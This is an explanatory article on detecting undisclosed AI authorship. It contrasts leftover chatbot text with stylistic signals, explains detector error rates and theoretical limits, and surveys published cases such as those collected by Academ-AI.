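# Leftover chatbot text and writing style as evidence of undisclosed AI authorship

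## What the two kinds of evidence are

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting which word or part of a word is likely to come next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT lets people use such a model by exchanging messages with it. Since ChatGPT's public release in November 2022, people have pasted chatbot output into journal articles, encyclopedia entries and government reports, often without telling their readers. Someone who suspects this but has only the finished text can look for two kinds of evidence. Process residue is material left in a text from producing it with an AI tool, such as a prompt, a refusal, a remark to the user or stray markup. A stylistic signal is a pattern of wording, syntax or punctuation that is more common in model output than in human writing.

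People find residue by reading closely or by searching for fixed strings. Identifying stylistic signals requires stylometry, which measures writing style to infer who or what wrote a text. Most people encounter stylometry through detectors, software that uses a text's wording to score how likely it is to be machine-written. Watermarks, which a company deliberately adds to its model's output, are a separate kind of evidence.

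### Undisclosed machine authorship

The word "author" needs defining because a language model is not a person. In *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks*, Räz (2024) defines the author, whether a person or a model, as the entity that produced the relevant aspects of a text without merely reproducing them. The kind of text and its context determine which aspects are relevant. Someone who copies out the Bible, for example, is not its author. The definition is deliberately weak, since it doesn't require intention or the ability to answer for what one wrote. Academic publishers do require that ability. According to Glynn (2024), in *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, they broadly agree that researchers may not list an AI system as an author and must declare any use of one in the writing. A model can therefore be the author of a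 paragraph in Räz's sense, even though the paper may not list it as an author.

People hid authorship long before language models existed, for example through ghostwriting, in which one person writes a text and another takes the credit. Räz notes that how far readers expect ghostwriting to be disclosed depends on the kind of text. Readers of a celebrity memoir half expect a ghostwriter, but readers who admire a novelist or a scientist for the ability to produce the work expect the named author to have produced it. By the same standard, machine authorship is undisclosed when a model produced aspects of a text that readers expect, or current rules require, the named author to produce, and no disclosure is published with it.

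That definition depends on the disclosure rules. In its 2025 *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation*, the STM Association, a trade body of academic publishers, distinguishes refining a manuscript's language from drafting its content. Drafting includes generating text from prompts and using a tool to expand or rewrite text significantly. The association's 2023 guidelines treat disclosure of language refinement as unnecessary, but the association lets each publisher decide what authors must declare. A chemist who runs a finished draft through a grammar checker may therefore have nothing to disclose, while a colleague who has a model turn notes into paragraphs may break a rule by not disclosing it.

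There are three kinds of AI use to distinguish. In a fully generated text, a person writes a prompt and publishes the model's output. In light AI editing, a person drafts the text and a model polishes it. In a mixed text, the person and the model write different passages or take turns revising the same ones.

The line between human and AI authorship is not sharp. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes one writer who accepts an outline from a model but writes every sentence, and another who supplies the argument, receives a machine draft and then rebuilds every paragraph. Schnell doubts that a single boundary exists, since the ideas, structure, words and revisions may not all come from the same source. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, divide the amount of model editing into scope (the share of words affected) and intensity (how far those words moved from the original),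 and multiply the two to get an overall magnitude. A light polish of a whole essay and a heavy rewrite of two paragraphs can therefore have the same magnitude.

### Types of process residue

Most leftover chatbot text gets into a document when somebody copies text from a chat window and pastes it elsewhere. The types differ in what the person copied along with the words they wanted.

The most conspicuous leftover text is a chatbot's remarks to its user. A 2024 paper on lithium metal batteries in the journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* opened its introduction with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". The journal eventually retracted the paper. Glynn, who works at the University of Louisville's health sciences library and collects such cases, infers that the authors had asked a chatbot for an introduction and copied its preamble along with the introduction.

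Companies train chatbots to state their limits, which produces refusals and knowledge-cutoff notices. In *Radiology Case Reports*, the summary of a case involving a four-month-old patient broke off mid-sentence into "I'm very sorry, but I don't have access to real-time information", followed by "as I am an AI language model". A cutoff notice gives the date after which the model has no training data. One review of a possible COVID-19 treatment described the clinical evidence "As of my last knowledge update in September 2023", and the sentence stayed in the article after the journal issued an erratum.

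Interface labels are words from the chatbot's screen. Early versions of ChatGPT had a button marked "Regenerate response", and authors who selected a whole answer with the mouse sometimes copied the label too. According to a correction to a paper in *Toxins*, the authors had used ChatGPT to edit the English of some newly added content and had overlooked the label in their haste.

The instructions a user types (prompts) and the blanks a chatbot leaves for the user to fill in (placeholders) can also end up in the published text. For example, Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, an advice page that volunteer editors maintain, quotes a complaint about misinformation in "the article about [Entertainer's Name]".

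Citation codes are placeholders that can appear in place of links when someone copies a ChatGPT answer out of the chat window, where the links work. Wikipedia's editors first noticed the "turn0search0" family of codes in February 2025. In one article about a school, a sentence on its examination status ends in "citeturn0search1". The Washington Post, in a story carried by the Daily Herald, found an older code, "oaicite", attached to some of the web addresses in the footnotes of the Make America Healthy Again report, which the White House issued in 2025. The Post also found that several of the cited studies did not exist. PolitiFact noted that a later version of the report replaced the fake citations with real sources.

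Tracking tags are short additions to a web address that the destination site can use to identify where a visitor came from. ChatGPT may add "utm_source=chatgpt.com" to the links it supplies, and that tag remains in a newspaper link in the Wikipedia article on the rugby league coach Sam Burgess. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in November 2025 that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had complained to the European Ombudsman about a European Commission reply, saying that ChatGPT had generated at least one link in it.

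The last type is Markdown in the wrong place. Markdown formats plain text with symbols, such as hash signs for headings and asterisks for bold, and chatbots use it by default. Wikipedia uses a different markup language, in which a hash sign starts a numbered list, so an article on the French commune of Villers-Chief showed the headings "Geography", "History" and "Population" as list items. This is the weakest type because programmers and Reddit users write Markdown by hand every day, and newcomers may assume that Wikipedia accepts it.

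### Stylistic signals

The best-known stylistic signals are single words. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* lists "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" among the hallmarks of ChatGPT's prose. Other signals are habits of syntax, such as following a fact with an "-ing" phrase about its importance. Wikipedia's editors give the example of an Algerian town whose closeness to the capital was described as "further enhancing its significance as a dynamic hub of activity and culture".

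Researchers also measure properties that no reader would notice. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, used 14 simple features to compared about 5,000 human texts with about 40,000 generated by eight models. Two features separated the groups most consistently: lexical diversity (the variety of a text's vocabulary) and entropy (how evenly a text uses the words in it). Both were higher in the machine texts. Three models then edited human documents, producing about 273,000 edited versions. Editing raised lexical diversity only slightly and lowered entropy. It had its largest effect on the share of content words relative to function words such as "the" and "of", which fell sharply but had mattered little for recognising generated text. At least with these editors, an edited human text therefore does not resemble a weaker version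 of a machine text, and it stays close to its human original on these features.

Residue appears in one identifiable spot, so a single line of it is as strong a sign in a paragraph as in a book. A stylistic signal is a rate measured across the whole text. People use "delve" too, so one instance is weak evidence, but an unusual number of such words over several pages starts to suggest AI authorship. Short texts therefore provide little evidence for stylometry. Glynn judges that light proofreading would remove residue, which means a collection like Glynn's captures the careless cases. Style is harder to remove by proofreading, but it changes with each generation of models. Alex Reinhart, who studied ChatGPT's wording, told WHYY for *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* that some patterns from earlier versions had already shrunk or disappeared.

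### What each kind can prove

People normally accept that the person who signs a text wrote it, until some evidence conflicts with that. Räz divides such evidence into internal evidence, found in the text itself, and external evidence, such as dates and metadata. Internal evidence can prove authorship when only one entity could have produced a feature of the text. Leftover chatbot text comes close to this standard, because hardly anyone writing an article about a school would type "turn0search0" themselves.

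Residue shows only that somebody pasted a tool's output and did not check the result. It does not show how much of the surrounding text came from the tool, or which of the three cases applies. The *Toxins* paper contained the same button label that a wholly generated paper might contain, but by its authors' account, ChatGPT was used only for language editing. Wikipedia's editors note that a tracking tag proves ChatGPT was involved, but that the writer may have used it only to find a source for a sentence that already existed.

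Failure to check a paper can matter more than whether a chatbot wrote it. After a reader found "regenerate response" in the reference list of a *PLOS ONE* paper, a re-examination showed that 18 of the 76 references appeared not to exist. Peer reviewers, copyeditors and typesetters had all missed them.

Style supports a more modest conclusion, that the wording resembles model output. Schnell sets out three steps from there to an accusation: a claim that a model produced the text, then a claim about what a particular person did, then a claim that the person broke a rule. Each step needs its own evidence. A detector can help with only the first step or two, because some people write prose that resembles a model's and others revise a model's prose until it resembles their own.

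Neither kind of evidence shows who had the ideas. For Schnell's own paper, for example, GPT-5.6 Pro connected the question to statistical decision theory, proposed early structures and generated portions of early drafts. Schnell then corrected the argument and rewrote most sections. Readers know this because Schnell recorded it. Leftover phrases and word frequencies in the final version could not have shown which ideas began with the model.

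### Three borderline cases

The em dash is probably the most famous supposed sign of AI writing. Like residue, it appears at a specific spot on the page, but it is a stylistic signal because people have always used it and only its frequency can count as evidence. Wikipedia's editors hold that models use it more often than nonprofessional writers do in the same genre, and advise combining it with other signs. They add that OpenAI tried to suppress it in GPT-5.1. Formal evidence is limited because, according to *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), which links models' use of the em dash to training on Markdown, earlier researchers had hardly analysed it.

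A fabricated reference is harder to classify. In a passage on Ohm's law, ChatGPT cited a 1967 article by C. L. Fortescue, who had died more than thirty years earlier. Such a reference is part of the answer the user wanted, so it falls outside the definition of residue, although, like residue, it appears in one spot and shows that nobody checked. It is weaker evidence of a machine, because people also insert wrong references. Between 2018 and 2023, a design flaw in Wikipedia's editing software led human editors to cite irrelevant medical papers by accident, including a paper about rat livers in a list of Disney television films. A text whose references are all real may still be AI-written. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, the nonprofit Wiki Education reports that only 7% of the articles flagged as AI-written had fake sources, while more than two-thirds failed verification, meaning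 that they cited real sources for statements those sources did not contain.

A paper about chatbots may quote "as an AI language model" deliberately. A search for the phrase will find that paper, but the match doesn't show that a chatbot wrote any of it. Whether a phrase is residue depends on how it got into the text, which a search engine can't determine. Glynn therefore examined every search result by hand and excluded suspicious phrasing that the context justified.

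### Measures of error

A detector gives each text a score and flags those that score above a threshold, which somebody has to choose. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a method wrongly flags. The false-negative rate is the share of machine-written texts that it misses. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of machine-written texts that it catches, or one minus the false-negative rate. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. A search for residue produces no score, but it has the same error rates. Its false positives are mostly quotations and coincidences, and its false negatives include every machine-written text whose residue somebody removed while proofreading.

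Prevalence is the share of texts in a population that are machine-written. It depends on the population, not the detection method, and people easily forget it. A false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a method flags. To judge whether a flagged essay is machine-written, a teacher also needs some idea of how common machine-written essays are in the class. Because prevalence varies, the same detector can be right about most of the essays it flags in one school and wrong about most of them in another.

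The likelihood ratio measures the weight of a piece of evidence by how many times more probable that evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. The ratio is very large for "turn0search0" in an encyclopedia article, but probably not far above 1 for a single "delve". A detector's score of "98% AI-generated" may not be a likelihood ratio or the probability that a machine wrote the text. Schnell points out that the figure could equally be an estimated share of AI-like sentences or a rescaled model score.

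All the error rates depend on what the tester counts as machine-written. If one tester labels lightly edited essays "human" and another labels them "machine", they can report different false-positive rates for the same software on the same essays.

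## What probability theory predicts for each kind

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule combines prevalence with the likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence to give the probability that a text is machine-written. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the number of machine-written texts for each human-written one:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

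Some forensic scientists present evidence to courts in the same form.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90. A residue phrase appears in 0.5% of machine texts and in one human text per million, so it has a likelihood ratio of 5,000. If 20% of texts are machine-written, the odds that a text is machine-written start at 1 to 4. A flag raises them to 22.5 to 1, and the phrase raises them to 1,250 to 1. The table shows the average results to expect from 10,000 texts when 20% are machine-written and when 1% are.

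| Prevalence | Method | Machine texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Detector | 1,800 of 2,000 | 80 of 8,000 | 96% |
| 20% | Phrase | 10 of 2,000 | 0.008 of 8,000 | 99.9% |
| 1% | Detector | 90 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 48% |
| 1% | Phrase | 0.5 of 100 | 0.01 of 9,900 | 98% |

At 20% prevalence, the detector is much better than the phrase at finding machine texts, and few of its flags are wrong. At 1%, human texts outnumber machine texts so heavily that an accusation based on a flag would be wrong slightly more often than right. A weaker detector does much worse. Schnell gives the example of one with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, where only about 16% of flags are right at 1% prevalence. The phrase remains reliable at 1%, but a search of 10,000 texts would often find no instances of it.

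The phrase is strong evidence only if about one human-written paper in a million contains it, a figure that is hard to check and depends on the population. In a journal about chatbots, one human-written paper in 10,000 might quote the phrase. The likelihood ratio would then fall to 50, below the detector's, and at 1% prevalence only about a third of the matches would be correct. No ratio, however large, produces certainty. As Schnell points out, certainty would require a text that no human could have written, and a person can type any string of characters.

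Failing to find the phrase is almost no evidence of human authorship. The phrase is missing from 99.5% of machine texts and practically all human ones, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.995. At 20% prevalence, a text without it still has a 19.9% chance of being machine-written. Searching for many phrases helps only a little. If 5% of machine texts contained any leftover chatbot text, a clean search would lower the chance to 19.2%. A clean result from the detector is much stronger evidence, because only 200 (about 2.5%) of the 8,120 texts it leaves unflagged are machine-written.

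### The limit on any detector

Whether anyone could build a detector that good depends on how much human and machine writing overlap. A human and a model each have some probability of writing any given essay. Adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for every possible essay gives the overlap, and the total variation distance (TV) is one minus the overlap. TV is 0 when the two sources are statistically identical and 1 when no essay could come from both. It is also the largest possible gap, for any set of texts, between the probability that a machine text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its recall minus its false-positive rate cannot exceed TV.

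Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC, a standard measure of a detector's performance across all thresholds. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. At each false-positive rate, recall can be at most that rate plus TV, and never more than 1. The area under that line is the limit:

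AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.595, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 11% of machine texts. With a TV of 0.5, the figures are 0.875 and 51%. The detector in the worked example is possible only if the TV is at least 0.89.

This much is a theorem, but the pessimistic conclusion that detection will become steadily harder also assumes that TV shrinks as models improve, and the evidence for that is thin. Sadasivan and colleagues trained small networks of increasing size on artificial sequences of three tokens (words or parts of words), for which they could compute TV exactly. They also compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, after collapsing the vocabulary into five categories. TV fell as model size increased in both tests. But GPT-2 was trained only to imitate web text, whereas companies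 train chatbots further to give helpful answers, which can move their prose away from ordinary human writing.

The limit has little bearing on residue. A search for the phrase in the worked example would have an AUROC of about 0.5025, hardly better than guessing, because the phrase is missing from 99.5% of machine texts. Yet each match is much stronger evidence than a flag from the detector. Even if style no longer distinguished machine text from human text, one carelessly pasted line could still reveal that an author had used a chatbot.

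### Longer texts and more samples

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a small TV between single sentences can become a large one between collections of sentences. Suppose 55% of machine sentences and 45% of human sentences have some feature, the two kinds differ in no other way, and each sentence is independent of the rest. The TV is then 0.1 for one sentence, about 0.68 for 100 and about 0.96 for 400. In general, the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/TV², so halving the TV quadruples the text required. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

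The two results are compatible, as Schnell explains. The limit applies to whatever text the detector is given, and the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing is usually larger for longer texts. The disagreement is about which situation is typical, and the assumptions behind the reply matter to that question.

One assumption is that sentences are independent. Sentences in an essay share a topic and a style, so each new one partly repeats evidence from earlier ones. Chakraborty and colleagues also derived a version for dependent sentences, which requires more sentences. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, proved that errors can fall exponentially with length even when each token depends on all the tokens before it. Their test distinguishes one known model from a source that differs measurably from it. The tester must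 be able to read or estimate that model's word probabilities, but a teacher usually doesn't know which model a student might have used.

The reply also treats a text as either all human or all machine. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) considers machine texts in which some sentences, such as stock phrases, are what a person would write. If these sentences make up a share *a* of the text, the main term in the required length grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*)². That means four times as much text when the share is half, and a hundred times as much when it is nine tenths. The same arithmetic applies to a mixed text in which a person wrote those sentences.

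There also has to be more text to collect. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a Twitter account, which may have a long history of posts, but a student hands in one essay. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, notes that their reply offers no useful guarantee for a single sample when the total variation distance (TV) is small.

Garland's main objection applies to both papers because they assume one known distribution of human writing. A university has thousands of students who write differently, and some may write much as a model does. If a tenth of them are within a TV of 0.05 of model output, any detector with 80% recall will wrongly flag at least 7.5% of human-written essays on average. If the most model-like student is at a TV of 0.05 from model output and the university caps every student's false-positive rate at 1%, recall cannot exceed 6%. These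 figures are also illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If they are roughly right, better software won't solve the problem, though collecting more writing from each student might.

### The cost of erasing each kind

An author who notices a line of leftover chatbot text can delete it in a few seconds, which lowers the likelihood ratio in the worked example from 5,000 to 0.995.

A stylistic signal runs through the whole text. A ratio of 90 could come from 200 independent sentences that each favour machine authorship by only about 2%, because the individual ratios multiply. Rewriting ten of them so that they favour neither side lowers the total to about 72, and rewriting half of them still leaves about 9.5. The editor also can't see which sentences matter, because no single one looks suspicious.

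Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, calculated how much of a model's text an editor must replace to make it undetectable. They assume that the editor replaces each token with the same fixed probability. The threshold depends on the largest ratio between the probability the model gives a word and the probability the most similar human writer gives it. If that ratio is 2, replacing half the tokens can make the text indistinguishable from that writer's work, however long it is. If the ratio is 10, the editor has to replace 90%. Below the threshold, the best test's errors still shrink towards zero as the text gets longer.

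Their result does not cover clear-cut residue, because they assume that no single token can identify the source with certainty. The editor they model also replaces tokens without looking at them, while a real author who reads "as an AI language model" knows what to delete.

Style takes more work to erase than leftover chatbot text, but the difference is much smaller for someone willing to use a humanizer, a tool that rewrites machine text so that detectors score it as human. Experiments have to measure how much recall detectors keep after such rewriting. What a humanizer removes may also be unrecoverable. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) found that cleaning up a text could undo some character-level disguises but could not recover words replaced by synonyms.

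### Drift in human writing

Style can also become weaker evidence when nobody is trying to hide anything. If people pick up habits from models, human writing moves closer to machine writing and TV falls. A detector with a fixed threshold then flags more human texts. If the false-positive rate in the worked example rose from 1% to 3%, the likelihood ratio would drop from 90 to 30, and the number of human texts flagged at 20% prevalence would rise from 80 to 240.

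Two papers give reasons to expect some drift. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) suggests that researchers who often read model output may unconsciously adopt its style. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites Geng and Trotta, who found that some words associated with ChatGPT later became less frequent in papers while others kept rising. They argued that human editing and adaptation were making simple word-based detection unstable.

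Human writing also changes for other reasons. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) trained an existing method for estimating the prevalence of machine-written text on data from 2010, then applied it to research abstracts from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The method estimated that 15.1% of sentences were machine-written, although the true share was presumably close to zero.

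Residue is largely unaffected by this, because people don't pick up strings like "turn0search0" from reading them often. But when a company renames a button or fixes the way its citations copy, that kind of residue stops appearing in new texts, and searching for it finds fewer of them.

### How far apart the two kinds of text are today

None of these theorems gives the actual TV between human and machine text, and nobody can calculate it directly because there are far too many possible texts. Researchers can instead build a detector and measure its recall minus its false-positive rate. TV must be at least as large as this difference, so a good detector proves that TV is large. Garland stresses that a bad detector doesn't prove that TV is small, because a better one might have succeeded.

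The minimum TV is high for unedited output. Ren and colleagues report accuracy above 99% when a detector's training data match the texts it judges, which implies a TV of at least 0.98 on equal numbers of human and machine texts. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) report a best recall at 1% false positives that implies a TV of at least 0.92 for unedited model output, but a minimum of only 0.30 for human text that a model had rewritten. They used four fairly small open models, and the 0.30 could reflect weak detectors as easily as real overlap.

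A large total variation distance between human and AI text doesn't guarantee that a particular detector will work. After the release of GPT-5.4, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram, a commercial detector that was nearly perfect on older models, labelled only 34% of the new model's texts as AI-written or AI-assisted. Human text for comparison is also getting harder to obtain. Text from before 2022 is safely human but increasingly dated, and anything newer on the internet may have come from a model. A current measurement would need new writing from people whom the researchers could somehow prevent from using a model.

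## Published documents caught by leftover chatbot text

The first people to find chatbot text in published papers searched for phrases that hardly any author would leave in on purpose, then read the results. This method needs no sample of purely human writing for comparison. The largest collection made this way is Academ-AI, run by Alex Glynn, who analysed its first 768 suspected cases in November 2025. Most of the quoted passages leave little doubt that a chatbot was involved. It is much harder to say how many other papers contain unnoticed chatbot text, and researchers disagree about whether searching for phrases is worth the effort.

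### Searches before Academ-AI

Before ChatGPT was released, Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, and his collaborators were already collecting "tortured phrases", the odd wording that results when software swaps words for synonyms to disguise copied text. Times Higher Education's *Scientific sleuths use ‘tortured phrases’ to find research fraud* (2022) gives the examples "kidney disappointment" and "uncooked records", along with a 2019 conference paper that called the politician Mitt Romney "Glove Romney". By the end of September 2022, the Institute of Physics had withdrawn nearly 500 papers, many of which had come under suspicion because of such phrases.

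Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener automatically checks published papers against lists of known phrases. Several publishers and research institutions, including the Association for Computing Machinery, now use it, but someone still has to read what it finds. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a 2014 autism paper that the tool flagged for the term "super vector machine". The correct term is "support-vector machine", and several researchers thought the mistake was a typing error. Cabanac's collaborator Alexander Magazinov went through the paper by hand and found no other suspect phrase.

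After ChatGPT's release, Cabanac also began looking for its leftover text. One of his early finds was the phrase "Regenerate response" in a mathematical physics paper in *Physica Scripta*. The journal published the paper in its September 2023 issue and a retraction naming ChatGPT in its October issue.

Many more people began searching in March 2024, when the battery paper with the "Certainly, here" introduction became notorious. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The latest crisis* (2024) describes amateurs scanning the literature for similar phrases and finding some alarming results, but advises examining those results more closely before calling the problem widespread. Artur Strzelecki, of the University of Economics in Katowice, then searched more systematically, focusing on journals indexed in Scopus and Web of Science, which universities use to judge where their staff publish. He found undeclared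 chatbot text in well-regarded journals, mostly in medicine and computer science, and other researchers were already citing many of the papers.

In May 2025, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) reported that the blog's list of papers with evidence of ChatGPT writing had nearly 100 entries. Academ-AI's list was already several times longer.

### How Academ-AI works

Glynn collects academic documents, including journal articles, conference papers and textbooks, that appear to contain chatbot text but do not declare any use of AI. To find them, Glynn searches the academic literature for phrases typical of chatbots and reads each result in context. The collection excludes documents that only quote a chatbot.

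Context also matters for ordinary words. "I" is unremarkable in an essay by one person, but a six-author paper in *Cluster Computing* about routing messages between vehicles contains a request for anyone with more details to "please provide them so that I can offer more specific insights". None of these words is suspicious by itself, but the six authors seem to be offering to help their own reader write the paper.

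A few cases rest on evidence other than wording. For example, an article in *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* included an AI-generated picture of a rat with anatomically impossible genitals. The journal retracted the article three days after publishing it.

The first version of the analysis, from 2024, covered 500 cases. The table shows how often some features appeared in them. A case can have several features, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

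| Feature of the text | Share of the first 500 cases |
|---|---|
| First-person singular ("I", "my") | 55.2% |
| Reference to a knowledge cutoff | 49.0% |
| "Certainly, here" | 31.8% |
| Second-person address to the user | 13.8% |
| "Regenerate response" | 11.6% |
| Self-description as a language model | 8.6% |
| Warning about lack of access to data | 8.6% |

The phrase people most associate with these mistakes, "as an AI language model", belongs to one of the rarest groups. The most common feature, the first-person singular, is also the weakest evidence on its own. Glynn thinks this helps explain how so many cases got past peer review, since a reviewer may take a stray "I" for clumsy writing. Missing a reference to "my last knowledge update" is harder to excuse, because a reviewer should see that something is wrong even without recognising a chatbot.

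Glynn's collection, Academ-AI, has kept growing, probably to 1,054 examples by May 2026. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*, reports that figure for a database begun in March 2024. She credits the database to Cabanac, but her description closely matches Academ-AI.

### Which journals published them

About one in five of the first 500 cases came from major publishers with explicit policies against undeclared AI text. The journals in the collection were more likely than their peers to charge authors for publication, and they had higher fees and citation scores. The 768-case version reports the same pattern for fees and citations. Glynn finds this paradoxical because these journals should be able to afford careful editing.

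The pattern is weaker evidence of careless editing than it may seem, because Glynn compared journals, and journals differ greatly in size. A journal that publishes 5,000 papers a year has far more chances to miss leftover chatbot text than one that publishes 50. If larger journals also tend to charge more and attract more citations, the same pattern could appear even if every journal were equally careful with each paper. Settling this would require comparing the number of cases per thousand papers.

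### What happened after discovery

Journals had corrected or retracted only 15 of the first 500 cases, or 3%. They retracted six articles, formally corrected five, and made "stealth" corrections to five, changing them without telling readers. One article received a stealth correction and later a formal one, so these figures add up to 16. In the 768-case version, Glynn still describes the corrected share as extremely small.

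Formal action came a median of 104 days after publication. Retractions were faster than corrections, at 50 days compared with 120, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

Only one of the five formal corrections made the article comply with its publisher's rules. *Toxins* removed the stray button label and *Resources Policy* put brackets around the chatbot's words, but neither added a declaration of AI use to the article. The *European Journal of Mass Spectrometry* announced that it had updated a paper's acknowledgements to disclose ChatGPT, but Glynn found no disclosure in the paper, and the chatbot's text was still there.

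Even when a journal withdraws a paper containing leftover chatbot text, it may officially give another reason. The summary of the *Radiology Case Reports* article about a four-month-old patient broke off into a chatbot's apology. Cabanac posted screenshots of the apology in March 2024 on PubPeer, a website where researchers comment on published papers. On 20 March, The Scholarly Kitchen noted that the article was still unchanged. The journal later removed it, saying that the authors had not obtained the patient's informed consent. The editors added that the undisclosed use of AI had also broken the journal's policy but was not why they had removed the article.

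*PLOS ONE* was quicker to retract the paper with "regenerate response" in its reference list. The paper appeared in March 2024, and the journal retracted it in April after re-examining its references. The authors maintained that they had used only Grammarly, a writing assistant, although the phrase matches the label on ChatGPT's button. In another retraction, *Environmental Science and Pollution Research* referred only to "nonstandard phrases" and did not mention AI. Glynn thinks the wording may refer indirectly to the same label.

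Journals are also slow to correct papers with fabricated references. Rock-Torcivia describes a search of 2.5 million papers that found nearly 3,000 biomedical papers with such references. Journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of them, and never because of the references. A fabricated reference is arguably a more serious fault than a stray button label, so a journal's failure to correct leftover chatbot text doesn't necessarily mean that it doubts the evidence of AI use.

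### Cases outside science

The same mistake happens in other places where people paste text in a hurry. In November 2025, the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* printed a business story about car sales that ended with a chatbot's offer to write a snappier "front-page style" version and the question "Do you want me to do that next?" The editors told readers that someone had used AI to edit the report, in breach of the newspaper's policy, and removed the passage from the online version. A person could still have done all the reporting without AI.

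Readers of *Darkhollow Academy: Year Two*, a fantasy romance novel published in 2025, found the sentence "I've rewritten the passage to align more with J. Bree's style" in the middle of a chapter. J. Bree is another novelist in the same genre. The sentence shows that a model rewrote at least one passage, and it strongly suggests that someone had asked the model to imitate a particular living writer. A stylometric test might have found that the prose resembled a model's, but it could hardly have revealed that request.

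The Make America Healthy Again report, which contained "oaicite" codes, is a less clear case. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, attributed the citation problems to "formatting issues". Formatting could explain a garbled code, but not citations of studies that do not exist. Even so, the codes do not show who wrote the body of the report.

### Why the cases cannot be added up into a rate

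Leftover chatbot text can make it nearly certain that a single document involved undisclosed AI use. The collected cases show that the practice has reached journals with good reputations, but not how common it is, because authors who delete the leftover text aren't caught.

The number of machine-written papers cannot be reliably estimated from Glynn's total of 768 cases, because nobody has measured what share of such papers contain recognisable leftovers. If Glynn had found every case, the total would imply about 15,000 machine-written papers at a share of one in 20, and about 154,000 at one in 200. The share also probably changes as authors become more careful and companies redesign their chatbots. The growth from 500 to 768 cases is not a reliable measure of the trend either, since it partly reflects how long Glynn had been searching.

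This is why people estimating the scale of chatbot use usually count something other than giveaway phrases. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* reports that Andrew Gray, a librarian at University College London, counted words that chatbots overuse because they give a better measure of scale.

A collection also mostly contains phrases that its compiler knew to search for, so the shares in the table reflect Glynn's search terms as well as chatbots' habits. New kinds of trace keep appearing. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reports on nonexistent researchers in the academic record with names like "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen". Few people would have thought to search for such names in 2024. The names are also much weaker evidence than a chatbot's apology, because real people have them, and a searcher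 would need to establish that a particular Marcus Chen does not exist.

A repeated phrase may also come from a shared source unrelated to chatbots. James Heathers, who investigates errors in published research, found the same few mistakes in about 200 papers, including the garbled name "Kolmogorovor information complexity", according to Rock-Torcivia. Heathers suspects that a paper mill, a business that sells ready-made papers, sold variants of a single paper. Copying would be enough to explain the repeated mistakes, whether a person or a chatbot wrote the original.

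### Cases dated before ChatGPT

Of the first 500 cases, 6.8%, or 34, had publication dates before 2022. ChatGPT was not yet available, so these cases need another explanation.

Some of the dates may be wrong. A journal that is behind schedule can publish a paper in 2023 in an issue dated 2021, and a publisher can replace the online version of an older article. A few authors may have used earlier chatbots, which were much less capable and less widely used. The possibility that would most weaken Glynn's case is that people wrote some of these passages themselves. That is easy to imagine for passages containing "I" or "certainly", but not for those that refer to a knowledge cutoff.

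If people wrote all 34, then at least 6.8% of the collection was wrong, and some of the later cases are presumably wrong too. The later mistakes could be few, however. If the 34 papers were spread evenly over the ten years before 2022, people were producing three to four misleading passages a year, and at that rate only about ten of the several hundred later cases would be mistakes. If most of the 34 were dated 2021, late publication would be a likelier explanation, and the collection would be more reliable than the 6.8% figure suggests. In either case, the old papers provide a useful check on the collection, and few accusations of AI use are checked this way. They also give a reason to judge each case by its particular phrase instead of treating all entries as equally certain.

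### The dispute over hunting for phrases

Jaime Teixeira da Silva, who writes about research integrity, argues that searching for leftover chatbot text is unsustainable. The practical case for this view is strong. Volunteers do much of the searching, someone has to read every result, and an author can avoid detection with a minute's proofreading. As more authors learn which phrases to delete, the same amount of searching should find fewer cases.

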